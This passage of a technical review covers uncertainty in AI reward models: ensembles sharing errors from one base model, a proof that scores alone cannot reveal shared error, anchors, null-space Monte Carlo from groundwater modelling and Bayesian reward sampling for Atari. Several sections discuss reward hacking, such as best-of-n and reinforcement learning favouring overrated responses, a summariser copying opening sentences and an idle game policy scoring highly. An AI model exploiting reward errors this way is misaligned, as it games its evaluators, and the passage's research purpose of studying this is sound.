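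Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They note that in earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, ensembles had made active learning more efficient in about three quarters of the tasks. They also note that most research on uncertainty had trained networks from scratch. But they did not pretrain several models to test this explanation, and they studied only summarisation, where random selection may be hard to beat. They also suggest that thousands of members might give adequate estimates. Adding members would give a more precise estimate of how much copies of one network vary, but it could not add variation that copying and retraining never produce.

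### How much of the spread is a different ranking

Some ensembles whose members share a design disagree much more in their raw scores. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models separately with the same data and settings. They used the models to score the responses in RewardBench, a test set that pairs each prompt with an accepted and a rejected response. On a scale from 1 to 20, the variance of the ten scores for an accepted response averaged between 4 and 6, which is a standard deviation of a little over 2.

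Much of this could come from the harmless, arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores, so Banerjee and colleagues also computed the variance of the margin between the accepted and rejected responses, where the constant cancels.

| RewardBench subset | Mean variance of accepted response's score | Mean variance of margin | Share of variation common to both responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 72% |
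| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 99% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. If the scores of the accepted and rejected responses varied equally and independently, the margin's variance would be twice the score's variance, or 8.44 on Chat. The actual figure is 28% of that, so about 72% of the variation moved both scores together and had no effect on the choice between the responses. On Reasoning, almost all of the variation moved both scores together.

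The margin test removes constants but not differences in scale. Suppose three models give a pair margins of 1, 2 and 4. The variance is 2.33, about the same as on Chat, but all three models choose the same response. Margins of −1, 0.5 and 2 have nearly the same variance, 2.25, but one model chooses the other response. To tell these cases apart, one would have to count how often the sign of the margin differs between models, or divide each model's margins by their typical size before comparing them.

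A small variance is ambiguous too. The ten models may agree on the Reasoning pairs, or they may give both responses in each pair nearly the same score, in which case tiny differences could still reverse the order. A minority of pairs accounts for much of the total variance, since the median variance of the margin is 1.38 on Chat and 0.01 on Reasoning, well below the means in the table.

These figures measure how much the members differ, while Gleave and Irving measured whether the differences coincide with errors. The figures are therefore compatible with the weak correlation in the summarisation experiment.

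The policy objective in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, by the same three researchers, penalizes departures from the starting policy more heavily on responses whose rewards have a high variance σ² across the ensemble. The best policy therefore multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/(βσ²)) instead of exp(r/β). Banerjee and colleagues' version keeps the ordinary KL penalty but replaces each reward with its distance from a variance-weighted average for that prompt, divided by σ².

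Banerjee and colleagues tested the second version with twenty reward models built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, using a separate reward model as the measure of true quality. With ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy had a 28% to 64% chance of ending up worse than it started, depending on how far they let it move, compared with 5% to 7% under the variance-aware objective. A smaller policy, Pythia-1.4B, gained little when it stayed close to its starting point, but at the largest distance its chance of ending up worse fell from 38% to 25%. So disagreement can be useful even when all the members share a base model.

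The theory behind both versions assumes that each reward model's score is the true reward plus noise that averages to zero. If that were true, averaging enough members would recover the true reward. But when all members are built on one pretrained model, their average converges on whatever that model and the preference data jointly produce. This can differ from the true reward, and the variance among members does not include that difference.

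### What reward models inherit from a base model

Christian and colleagues, whose experiments on Gemma and Llama are described above, give evidence of such an inherited tendency. To measure how much the ten public reward models differed, they took words from an established psychological list that labels words about individual goals "agency" and words about relationships "communion". Each model scored every word as an answer to 54 questions, half asking for the greatest thing ever, in various phrasings, and half for the worst.

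For the question about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models favoured agency words and the Gemma-based models favoured communion words. These preferences reversed for the question about the worst thing. The reversal is evidence against a simple preference for familiar words, which would rank the same words highly for both questions. The choice of base model shifted the rankings by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. On average, the Gemma-based models' top 10 contained 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top 10 contained 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

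The public models also differed in their training data and developers, so this effect size is not due to the base model alone. In an earlier analysis by the same group, the choice between Gemma and Llama accounted for 27% of the variation in how such models rank words. The two models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves avoid this problem because they differed only in their base model.

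As the gap between the two models narrowed during training, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy". Two public models still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. The controlled runs may also have kept more of the base model than full training would have, because they used low-rank adaptation, which trains small additions to the network and leaves its original weights unchanged.

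Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the base models' own word probabilities. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy can be inverted to give the reward that would turn one language model into another, which is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. They computed this reward for all 21 pairings of seven Llama models with three Gemma models, weighting each word by its average probability so that words neither model would use did not dominate. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size. Some of that growth may come from the weighting, which produces larger scores when a model concentrates its probability on fewer words.

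Five reward models built on Gemma would presumably all inherit the preference for communion words, so it would not show up as disagreement among them. Christian and colleagues did not measure this directly because they used fixed random seeds and so could not compare copies of the same base model. Adding Llama-based members would expose the difference between the two families, but not a tendency that both acquired from similar web text.

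### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can find such an error. Leaving out constants that depend only on the prompt, write member j's score for a response as

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the response's true quality, c is the error that all members share on that response, and uⱼ is member j's individual error.

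Suppose three members give response A the scores 3, 4 and 5, and response B the scores 2, 3 and 4. The individual errors are −1, 0 and 1 for both responses. At least two explanations fit these scores.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| First account: quality | 4 | 3 |
| First account: shared error | 0 | 0 |
| Second account: quality | 3 | 4 |
| Second account: shared error | +1 | −1 |

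In the first account A is better, and in the second B is better. All three members prefer A either way.

In general, one can choose any amount h for each response, add it to the quality and subtract it from the shared error. The sum (q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ still equals the original score, so the mean, minimum and variance of the scores don't change, and neither do the correlations between members. Afrin and Shihab require h to average zero across responses so that the shared error still averages zero, but h can still reverse the order of any two responses by quality. Adding members doesn't help, because h cancels from their scores too. The trade-off between quality and shared error is an unconstrained direction in the same sense as before, except that here the data are the ensemble's scores.

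This also means that a correlation between two reward models' scores does not prove that both track quality, because a shared mistake can produce the same correlation.

If one does assume a size for the shared error, it is easy to see what averaging achieves. Let each of five members have an error variance of 1, and let any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.6. The shared error then has variance 0.6 and each individual error has variance 0.4. Averaging divides only the individual part by five, so the mean keeps an error variance of 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68. The expected variance across the members' scores, with the usual divisor of four, is 0.4. (Afrin and Shihab divide by five and get 0.32.)

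Five such members reduce the error variance only as much as 1.47 independent ones would. Even with infinitely many members, it would not fall below 0.6. The next table shows results for five members with different values of the two parts.

| Shared error variance | Individual error variance | Expected variance across members | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
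| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.08 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |

Members disagree equally in each of the first three ensembles, although the error variance of the third is almost 40 times that of the first. Members of the last ensemble disagree five times as much as those of the second, but their mean is more accurate, so a developer who preferred the one with less disagreement would choose the less accurate ensemble.

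Best-of-n selection makes the remaining error matter more because it favours responses that the ensemble overrates. For normally distributed errors with variance v, Afrin and Shihab prove that the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average. With 16 candidates, this limit is 1.94 for v = 0.68 and 0.67 for v = 0.08. Going from 16 to 256 candidates raises both limits by about 41%. The chosen response's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the corresponding limit on average.

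The result can also cover a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors keep averaging zero and stay within the same variance limit at every step. Reinforcement learning can break that condition by moving the policy towards responses that the ensemble overrates.

### Simulations and real reward models

Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size (1 to 8), correlation (0 to 0.9) and number of candidates (2 to 32), using 50,000 prompts for each. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its limit, so both limits held but were loose, especially the second. Because the simulated errors were normally distributed, as the theory assumes, the simulations check the algebra and the code but not whether real reward models make errors of this kind.

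For a test with real models, they used five public reward models, three built on DeBERTa (a Microsoft language model), one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, whose answers a program could check. Only about 3% of the solutions were correct, but about 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution. Choosing the solution with the highest average score from the five reward models gave a correct one for 10% of the problems.

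Averaging the scores of five members gave a correct selection 2.8 percentage points more often than using single members (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and also reduced overstatement. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was detectably better than the plain mean, but the test used one task and a very weak policy, so small differences between methods would have been hard to see. One of these methods, CARE, is meant to separate quality from shared influences by assuming a particular statistical structure, which is a legitimate way around the proof if the assumption is right.

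In another of their tests, averaging four reward models from the same three families reduced error no more than averaging about 1.5 independent models would. This suggests that different base models still share much of their error, but the figure depends on another reward model used as a stand-in for true quality. That model's mistakes affect the comparison with all four members, so they can look like an error that the four share.

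### Training on the prompts where members disagree

A developer might still use disagreement to choose training data, as in the active-learning experiment. In a small pilot of this, Afrin and Shihab trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on preference pairs for three rounds, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. One version used the prompts on which the ensemble disagreed most, and the other used the same number of random prompts. In both, the response with the higher mean score from the ensemble counted as preferred.

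A separate reward model then scored the policies on 120 prompts. In each of three pairs of training runs, the policy trained on high-disagreement prompts scored higher, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The mean difference was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The exact test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible with three pairs, so the pilot could not have produced a significant result by that test. It remains unclear whether training on high-disagreement prompts improves scores.

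The design also limits what such a pilot could show about shared errors, because the ensemble's mean supplied the labels. Any error common to all its members therefore entered the training data, whichever prompts the algorithm picked. The high-disagreement prompts may also have been longer or harder than the random ones. Afrin and Shihab describe controls for length, initial score and size of the training update, but did not run them.

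### Anchors outside the ensemble

Measuring an error that all members share requires an outside source of information about quality. Afrin and Shihab call this source an anchor. It could be a program that checks answers or a reward model that is not in the ensemble.

One imperfect anchor is not enough to measure the error that all members share. If the anchor's score is quality plus an error η, subtracting it from the ensemble's mean score leaves ē − η, where ē is the error of the mean. When η is independent of the ensemble's errors, the variance of this difference exceeds the variance of ē by the variance of η. This excess is indistinguishable from shared error, because the same η enters the comparison with every member.

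The solution is to use two anchors with independent errors η₁ and η₂. Measuring the ensemble's error ē against each anchor gives ē − η₁ and ē − η₂. In the covariance of these two quantities, the terms involving η₁ or η₂ average out, which leaves the variance of ē. In a simulation where the true value was 0.625, the single-anchor estimate rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as the anchor became noisier, while the two-anchor estimate stayed at about 0.62.

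This method depends heavily on the anchors being independent. Suppose one anchor is built on the same pretrained model as the ensemble and makes the same shared error c, plus some noise of its own. Subtracting its score cancels c, so the covariance contains only the averaged individual errors. In the example with five members, the estimate would be 0.08 instead of 0.68, and the method would miss the shared error it was meant to detect, even if the second anchor were perfectly independent.

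Real reward models are questionable anchors. Afrin and Shihab compared two, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral. The two models' rankings of responses had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they cannot both be good measures of quality on open-ended prompts. Choosing anchors from different model families also does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

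An answer checker avoids this problem where one exists, but turning its results into a guarantee takes a lot of data. On the mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of responses to estimate an upper limit on the ensemble's error variance. The estimates were typically about 0.017, but the margin for sampling error was 0.61, so the resulting guarantees were no tighter than the limit already implied by the range of the scores. They calculate that reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

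For open-ended writing, the obvious anchor is new human judgement, which Afrin and Shihab did not have. The new judgements would need to come from people working under different conditions from the original raters. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier summarisation project in which a model trained on 60,000 comparisons merely copied the opening sentences of articles. The project's researchers blamed time pressure, which had led raters to prefer copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. If the same hurried people had rated more summaries, they would have kept favouring the copied ones.

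## Null-space Monte Carlo in groundwater modelling

Retraining copies of a model produces only the variation that new random seeds happen to cause. A more deliberate approach is to calculate which directions in parameter space the data leave unconstrained, then move the fitted model along them. Groundwater modellers developed this into a working method, called null-space Monte Carlo, in the 2000s. "Monte Carlo" is the usual name for calculations that rely on many random draws.

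A groundwater model divides the ground into cells and calculates how water, and anything dissolved in it, moves between them. Every cell needs a hydraulic conductivity, which measures how easily water passes through the rock or sand there, so a model can have hundreds of thousands of parameters. A site may have only a few dozen wells in which to take measurements. Modellers calibrate the model by adjusting its parameters until the simulated water levels match the measured ones. But the water level in a well reflects the average conductivity of a broad area, and many arrangements of sand and clay would produce the same level. This doesn't affect predictions that depend only on the average. However, the time a pollutant takes to reach a drinking-water well may depend on a narrow channel of gravel that no measurement has revealed. *Efficient nonlinear predictive error variance for highly parameterized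 models* (Tonkin, Doherty and Moore, 2007) cites earlier work in which a model matched the water levels perfectly but its predictions of how pollutants spread could be 100% wrong.

The traditional remedy was to divide the region into a few zones with one conductivity each, so that the data determined every parameter. This makes the fit unique, but the real conductivity still varies within each zone, and the model can no longer show how much that variation matters. *Approaches to Highly Parameterized Inversion*, a US Geological Survey guide (Doherty, Hunt and Tonkin, 2010), describes a test of this problem in which modellers looked for the sites where a new observation well would most reduce uncertainty about how pumping would affect the water level near a stream. They repeated the calculation with identical conductivities and changed only how many parameters they treated as adjustable. With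 one multiplier per layer, or with 25 zones, the best sites appeared to lie far from both the pumping well and the place of interest, often where zones met. With 400 adjustable points, the best sites were close to both, as one would expect.

### The algorithm

Tonkin and Doherty (2009), in *Calibration-constrained Monte Carlo analysis of highly parameterized models using subspace techniques*, introduced the method. Modellers call a complete set of parameter values across the map a field. The procedure is as follows:

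1. Calibrate the model once to get a fitted field, p_c.
2. At p_c, calculate how much each simulated measurement changes when each parameter changes slightly. These sensitivities form a matrix X, with a row for each measurement and a column for each parameter.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to X. This finds a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space and gives each one a singular value, which measures how strongly it affects the simulated measurements. Directions with large singular values form the "solution space", and the rest form the null space.
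4. Draw a random field, p_r, from the prior.
5. Take the difference p_r − p_c and project it onto the null space, which discards its constrained part.
6. Add the remainder to p_c.
7. Run the model. If it no longer fits the measurements well enough, adjust the constrained directions until it does.
8. Return to step 4 and continue until there are enough samples.

If the columns of a matrix V₂ are the null-space directions at unit length, steps 5 and 6 amount to

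p_new = p_c + V₂V₂ᵀ(p_r − p_c).

In the two-weight reward model from the first section, the fitted weights are (1, 1) and the data constrain only their sum. If the random draw is (2.2, 0.4), it differs from the fitted weights by (1.2, −0.6), which splits into (0.3, 0.3) along the constrained direction and (0.9, −0.9) along the unconstrained one. Discarding (0.3, 0.3) and adding (0.9, −0.9) to the fitted weights gives (1.9, 0.1). The weights still add to 2, so the fit is the same, but the margin on the new pair, which differs by (1, −3), changes from −2 to 1.6.

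In a linear model, the null-space part of p_c cancels out of the formula, so each sample takes its unconstrained part entirely from the prior, no matter which of the equally good fits the modeller started from.

Because the projection leaves every draw at or near a good fit, it avoids most of the model runs that would be wasted by the simpler procedure of drawing fields from the prior and keeping the ones that fit. With many measurements, almost none of those fields would fit, and each would need a model run to check. Seismologists have a related technique, the "null-space shuttle". de Wit, Trampert and van der Hilst (2012), in *Toward quantifying uncertainty in travel time tomography using the null-space shuttle*, used it to find models of the Earth's interior that all matched the same earthquake data but whose typical variation in wave speed just above the core ranged from 0.2% to 0.6%.

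### Where to cut, and how noise enters

Few sensitivities are exactly zero, so the modeller has to decide how weakly a direction must affect the measurements to count as unconstrained. Suppose the position along one direction has a prior variance of τ², and moving one unit along it changes a measurement by s. The measurement has a noise variance of σ². Estimating the position means dividing the measurement by s, which also divides the noise by s, so the estimate has an error variance of σ²/s². Keeping the position at its prior mean gives an error variance of τ².

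Let τ be 1 and σ be 0.1. For a direction with a sensitivity of 1, estimation reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.01. At a sensitivity of 0.05, it raises the error variance from 1 to 4, so the modeller is better off ignoring the measurement. The cut belongs at a sensitivity of 0.1, where the error variance is the same with or without estimation.

Doherty and colleagues apply the same trade-off to the prediction of interest. As the modeller moves more directions into the solution space, the error from missing detail falls and the error from noise rises. The ideal cutoff is where the sum of the two errors is smallest.

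A sharp cutoff loses some information. A measurement with a sensitivity of 0.05 to a parameter direction is weak evidence, but combining it with the prior by Bayes' rule would still lower the variance in that direction from 1 to 0.8. Null-space Monte Carlo instead samples the direction with the full variance of 1. Doherty and colleagues therefore distinguish the error variance of a calibrated model from its Bayesian uncertainty, and note that the error variance is always higher.

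Noise makes the constrained directions uncertain too, but the projection gives every sample the same constrained part as p_c. Samples can differ there only through recalibration, which stops once the misfit falls below a chosen threshold and so leaves them at slightly different values. In a perfectly linear model with an exact null space, no sample would need recalibration, so the samples would not vary in the constrained directions. This would hardly matter in the two-weight example, where the variance of the new pair's margin after 100 comparisons would be 8 instead of 8.09.

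The threshold is often subjective. In most groundwater models, the misfit comes mainly from the model's simplifications rather than from the instruments, and nobody knows the statistics of that kind of error. Doherty and colleagues argue that setting the threshold too high does little harm, because the null space usually contributes most of the error.

### Recalibration in practice

Most samples need recalibration because groundwater models are non-linear. A direction that doesn't affect the fit at p_c can affect it further away. For example, a pumping test might determine only the product of a layer's conductivity and thickness. If both are scaled so that their calibrated values are 1, the product should be 1. Near (1, 1), raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the product almost unchanged, so (1, −1) is the unconstrained direction. But a larger step, to (1.5,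 0.5), gives a product of 0.75 instead of 1.

The sensitivities calculated at (1, 1) are still good enough to correct this. They imply that adding a small amount to both values raises the product by twice that amount, so the modeller adds 0.125 to each. The new values, (1.625, 0.625), have a product of 1.016, so this one correction removes 94% of the misfit.

Reusing the old sensitivities saves a lot of computing, because modellers often obtain them by changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the whole model. The first round of recalibration then needs only one or two runs per sample. In later rounds, Doherty and colleagues adjust a small number of "superparameters", combinations of parameters that span the solution space, which takes one run per superparameter. They suggest that two rounds are often enough, after which the modeller abandons a sample that still doesn't fit and goes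 on to the next.

For models that are still too slow, they suggest accepting a worse fit, drawing from a narrower prior, or treating more directions as constrained than really are. Accepting a worse fit tends to exaggerate the spread. The other two shorten the steps away from p_c, so they tend to understate it. Abandoning difficult fields probably understates it too, since the fields that moved furthest are the most likely to fail. If the modeller only cares about extreme outcomes, it is better to save computation by recalibrating only the samples whose predictions lie far from the middle after projection.

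The samples can contain finer detail than the calibrated model. Modellers usually estimate conductivity at scattered "pilot points" and interpolate between them, which gives an unrealistically smooth map. To restore the detail, they draw a random value for every cell, read off the values at the pilot points, and interpolate a smooth map from them. They then save the difference between the two maps and add it back during recalibration. If the pilot points are close enough together, this fine detail hardly affects the simulated well measurements, so including it adds little work to the recalibration. It can still affect a prediction such as the path of a pollutant.

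### Pushing one prediction to its limit

A modeller who wants to know only whether a well could become polluted doesn't need hundreds of samples. PEST's *Highly parameterised inversion*, a page in the documentation of the software that implements these methods, describes the purpose of such modelling as showing whether a planned course of action could have unwanted outcomes. Tonkin and colleagues search for such an outcome directly. Starting from the calibrated field, an optimiser changes the parameters to make one prediction as high or as low as possible while keeping a penalty Φ below a fixed limit:

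Φ = mᵀ C(m)⁻¹ m + (o − o_c)ᵀ C(ε)⁻¹ (o − o_c).

Here m is the null-space part of the change, and C(m) is its prior covariance. The simulated measurements are o for the new field and o_c for the calibrated one, and C(ε) is the covariance of the measurement noise. The penalty therefore grows if the field becomes implausible under the prior or if the simulated measurements move further than noise could explain. A limit of 9 corresponds to three standard deviations, or about 99.7% confidence for the interval between the lowest and highest predictions.

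In the two-weight model, this limit allows the margin on the new pair to range from about −10.5 to 6.5. Without the prior term, the margin would have no limits, because the optimiser could move along (1, −1) forever without affecting the fit.

Tonkin and colleagues tested the method on an invented site where a pollutant entered a shallow aquifer and a production well drew water from a deeper one, beneath a less permeable layer. The model had 792 adjustable conductivities. The data consisted of 520 noisy observations from 130 monitoring wells, none near the production well. They chose one of many random fields because the production well became polluted in it, although the well looked fairly safe in the calibrated model. They then searched for the highest peak concentration consistent with the data. To save time, they limited some searches to the parameter combinations that a quick calculation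 of particle paths had identified as important.

| Model or search | Peak concentration at the well (µg/L) | Computing time (CPU hours) |
|---|---|---|
| True field | 27.5 | – |
| Calibrated model | 11.1 | 120 |
| Maximum over 19 combinations | 25.6 | 60 |
| Maximum over 41 combinations | 54.5 | 125 |
| Maximum over all 792 parameters | 68.7 | 2,350 |

The times for the three searches don't include the calibration. The full search and the one over 41 combinations both reached concentrations above the true value, so either would have warned the well's owner. The search over 19 combinations reached concentrations only just below the true value. The test shows that the method can find a danger that the best fit misses, but it is a single case chosen for its difficulty, so it can't show how often the true value falls within the calculated limits.

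On Long Island, New York, they applied the method to a real leak of a petrol additive from a refuelling station. The calibrated model predicted a peak of 42 µg/L at a public supply well, and the search raised this to 61 µg/L. They skipped the full search over 1,305 parameters because it would have taken more than 10,000 CPU hours. They warn that failing to find a bad outcome does not prove it can't happen.

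A modeller can also add a feared outcome to the data, as if someone had observed it, and check whether plausible parameters can still fit all the data. In an example from Doherty and colleagues, the model could reproduce a particle's true travel time of 3,256 days only with an appreciably worse fit, so insisting on the best fit would have excluded the correct answer.

The directed search also needs a model whose outputs change smoothly with its parameters, and it must be repeated for each prediction. The same null-space Monte Carlo samples can be used for any number of predictions.

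### Comparisons with other methods

The standard way to sample a posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through parameter space in random steps and accepts or rejects each one according to how probable the new setting is. Given enough steps, it samples the posterior correctly without splitting parameter space into subspaces or assuming the model is nearly linear. But it usually needs a very large number of model runs, and Doherty and colleagues add that random steps often fail to reach all of a large null space.

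*Optimization and uncertainty assessment of strongly nonlinear groundwater models* (Keating, Doherty and colleagues, 2010) compared null-space Monte Carlo with DREAM, a Markov chain sampler. The comparison used a simplified model built to imitate the main features of a slow groundwater model. The simplified model was highly non-linear, with fairly many parameters and several local minima (places where the misfit is lower than anywhere nearby). Both methods performed well and their results agreed closely, which is encouraging because a method that starts from one fit could easily have missed the other minima. Keating and colleagues then applied null-space Monte Carlo to the full model, where they considered such efficient methods the only practical choice. The full model's results, which most needed checking, were therefore not checked against DREAM.

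In *Predictive uncertainty analysis of a highly parameterized groundwater model*, Yoon, McKenna and Hart (2012) used a different comparison, which resembles an ensemble of separately trained reward models. They set out to predict how long water would take to carry contamination to a set boundary in a layer of dolomite near the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for nuclear waste in New Mexico. The model had about 1,200 parameters and 1,380 observations. They calibrated it from 200 random starting fields, with up to 50 rounds of adjustment each, and kept the best 100. This took several months of computing.

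They then tried null-space Monte Carlo from 21 different fields. They had chosen 20 for their fit or predicted travel time, and the last was the average of all 200 starting fields. From each, they generated 200 samples, which needed only one or two rounds of recalibration. Depending on the variant, the method was roughly 20 or 80 times faster than calibrating from many starting points.

The predicted travel times were similar overall, but null-space Monte Carlo pulled them towards the calibration it started from. The average field was a good starting point for predicting travel times, but the map of where rock properties varied between samples looked quite different from the one from the 200 separate calibrations. Yoon and colleagues therefore suggest selecting the final samples from a larger set according to how well each one fits. Yoon, Hart and McKenna later published the comparison as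 a journal article, *Parameter estimation and predictive uncertainty in stochastic inverse modeling of groundwater flow* (2013).

The bias probably arises because the null space of a non-linear model differs from one good fit to another, and recalibration stops at the first acceptable fit it reaches. In a linear model with an exact null space, the starting point would not matter as long as the constrained part was the same. The separate calibrations are also an imperfect standard, because an optimiser's end points need not follow the posterior.

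*Predictive uncertainty analysis for a highly parameterized karst aquifer* (Baalousha, 2024) reports a less successful application. The northern aquifer of Qatar is karst, which is limestone in which water has dissolved cavities and channels, and its conductivity varies greatly over short distances. Baalousha calibrated a model to water levels recorded in 38 wells in 1958, before heavy pumping began, and then generated 200 samples.

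All 200 fields needed recalibration, and some needed more runs than the original calibration did. After recalibration, all of them fitted the well data. Conductivity varied most between fields where it was high, with standard deviations of up to 173 metres per day. Water levels also varied, with standard deviations of up to 4 metres in the middle of the aquifer.

Baalousha blames the strong non-linearity of the karst and concludes that the method offers little advantage over others in such cases. The extra runs are good evidence that the usual savings disappeared. The comparison with other methods has weaker support, because the study did not run any of them on the same aquifer. Placing the cut too high would also have spoiled the fit of the samples, and Baalousha reports no runs with a different cut.

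### From aquifers to reward models

The algorithm needs only a fitted model and its sensitivities, so in principle it also works for a reward model. Margins on the training pairs replace the simulated water levels, and a little further training replaces recalibration. The directed search would find the highest and lowest margins that a reward model could give a new pair while still fitting the preference data.

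Sensitivities are much easier to compute for neural networks. Backpropagation gives the effect of every parameter on a score with about as much computation as a few runs of the network, whereas Tonkin and colleagues would have needed 793 runs of their model to get the same information about one prediction. The obstacle is the size of X, which had under 2 million entries in the New Mexico study but would have nearly 5 trillion for the smallest reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues, with 220 million parameters and about 22,000 comparisons. A projection method for large networks therefore has to avoid storing X.

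The groundwater results also suggest two mistakes to avoid with reward models. Samples generated around one trained model may stay too close to it, as happened with the groundwater models in New Mexico, so starting from several would be safer. A developer who varies only the output layer keeps the features fixed and so has the same problem as the modellers who used 25 zones. The resulting spread could be misleading as well as too small.

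The prior is much harder to transfer to reward models. Conductivity is a property of the ground with physical units, and modellers have evidence about it besides the measurements used for calibration. In Qatar, for example, 11 pumping tests found that transmissivity (conductivity multiplied by the aquifer's thickness) ranged from 2.6 to 1,420 square metres per day. Geologists also know roughly how quickly conductivity changes from place to place, and they can reject a random field that looks unlike any real aquifer. Although Doherty and colleagues concede that the choice of prior is always partly subjective and that this outside knowledge is often weak, a modeller who doubts it can drill another hole to collect more evidence.

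A single weight in a neural network has no such meaning. Nobody can tell whether 0.3 is a plausible value for a particular weight, and no measurement outside the model would settle it. Even the distance between two sets of weights can be misleading, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights but leaves every score the same.

Developers therefore fall back on a conventional prior, such as a normal distribution with the same variance for every weight. As in the two-weight example, that variance sets the spread along unconstrained directions. People could more easily judge a prior on the scores, for instance by saying how much an answer could plausibly gain from length alone. But developers would then have to translate that judgement into a distribution over millions or billions of weights.

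## Sampling reward models from a posterior: games, language models and a 2026 comparison

Posterior sampling doesn't require a modeller to sort directions into constrained and unconstrained ones, as null-space Monte Carlo does. The sampler draws parameter settings in proportion to their prior probability multiplied by the probability they give to the recorded preferences, so it rarely draws settings that fit those preferences badly.

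Nobody can sample exactly from the posterior over a whole language model. The methods in this section vary only part of the network, replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, or both.

### Sampling rewards for Atari games

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), Brown, Coleman and colleagues sampled reward functions for Atari video games. Their data were 12 ranked recordings of mediocre play, which gave 66 comparisons. The learner inferred a reward for each screen without seeing the game's score, and Brown and colleagues used that reward to train a policy.

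Earlier Bayesian methods inferred the reward from a player's individual moves. To calculate how probable those moves were under a candidate reward, they had to find the best play for that reward, which took more than 10 hours per sample on a graphics processor. Brown and colleagues instead applied the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of recordings, which requires only each recording's total reward.

They trained a network to turn each screen into 64 features. Its training tasks included predicting the next screen, inferring the player's action and ranking the recordings. They then froze the network and defined the reward of a screen s as w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the screen's feature vector and only the weights w can vary. The total reward of a recording is w · Φ, where Φ is the sum of its feature vectors over all screens. The sums for the 12 recordings never change, so a Markov chain sampler can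 test a new w with 12 dot products. An ordinary laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

Each of the 66 comparisons uses the difference between two of the same 12 feature vectors, so together the differences span at most 11 dimensions. This leaves at least 53 of the 64 directions unconstrained. Along those directions, only the prior and the requirement that every w have length 1 limit the samples.

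The policies trained on the average sampled reward scored higher than the best recording in all five games. In Breakout, for example, the best recording scored 32 and the policy averaged 391. Training on the most probable reward gave slightly better results than training on the average in two games and worse results in three. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on the most probable reward scored 135, compared with 488 for the one trained on the average.

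### High means with poor worst cases

The samples also show how uncertain a policy's reward is. Brown and colleagues measured a policy's average feature sum, then used each sampled w to predict the policy's total reward. They drew 200,000 samples and reported the mean and 5th percentile of the predictions.

For the shooting game Beam Rider, they trained a policy on the real score and saved it at four stages, A to D. They compared these four versions with an idle policy, which never acts and so leaves the game running until the emulator times out.

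| Policy | Mean predicted reward | 5th percentile | True score | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The idle policy has the highest mean and by far the lowest 5th percentile, both because it runs for nearly 100,000 steps. Its mean is only 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for policy D, but it collects that reward for 34 times as long. Its 5th percentile is equivalent to losing 0.016 per step. The comparisons did not establish whether doing nothing is slightly good or slightly bad, and that small uncertainty in each step adds up over the run.

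A good policy can also have a wide spread. In Breakout, the player clears rows of bricks with a bouncing ball. Brown and colleagues compared the idle policy, which never releases the ball, with policy D and a policy trained on the most probable inferred reward. They then added one recording of the trained policy, ranked above the original 12, and one of the idle policy, ranked below them, and sampled reward models again.

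| Policy | True score | Mean before | 5th percentile before | Mean after | 5th percentile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on inferred reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the new recordings, a developer who went by the 5th percentile would have preferred the useless policy to the best one. Brown and colleagues suggest that this happened because no original recording scored above 32. None showed the ball reaching the top rows, so the comparisons left open the possibility that hitting them was bad. The wide spread correctly indicated that the trained policy was unfamiliar, which is compatible with excellent play.

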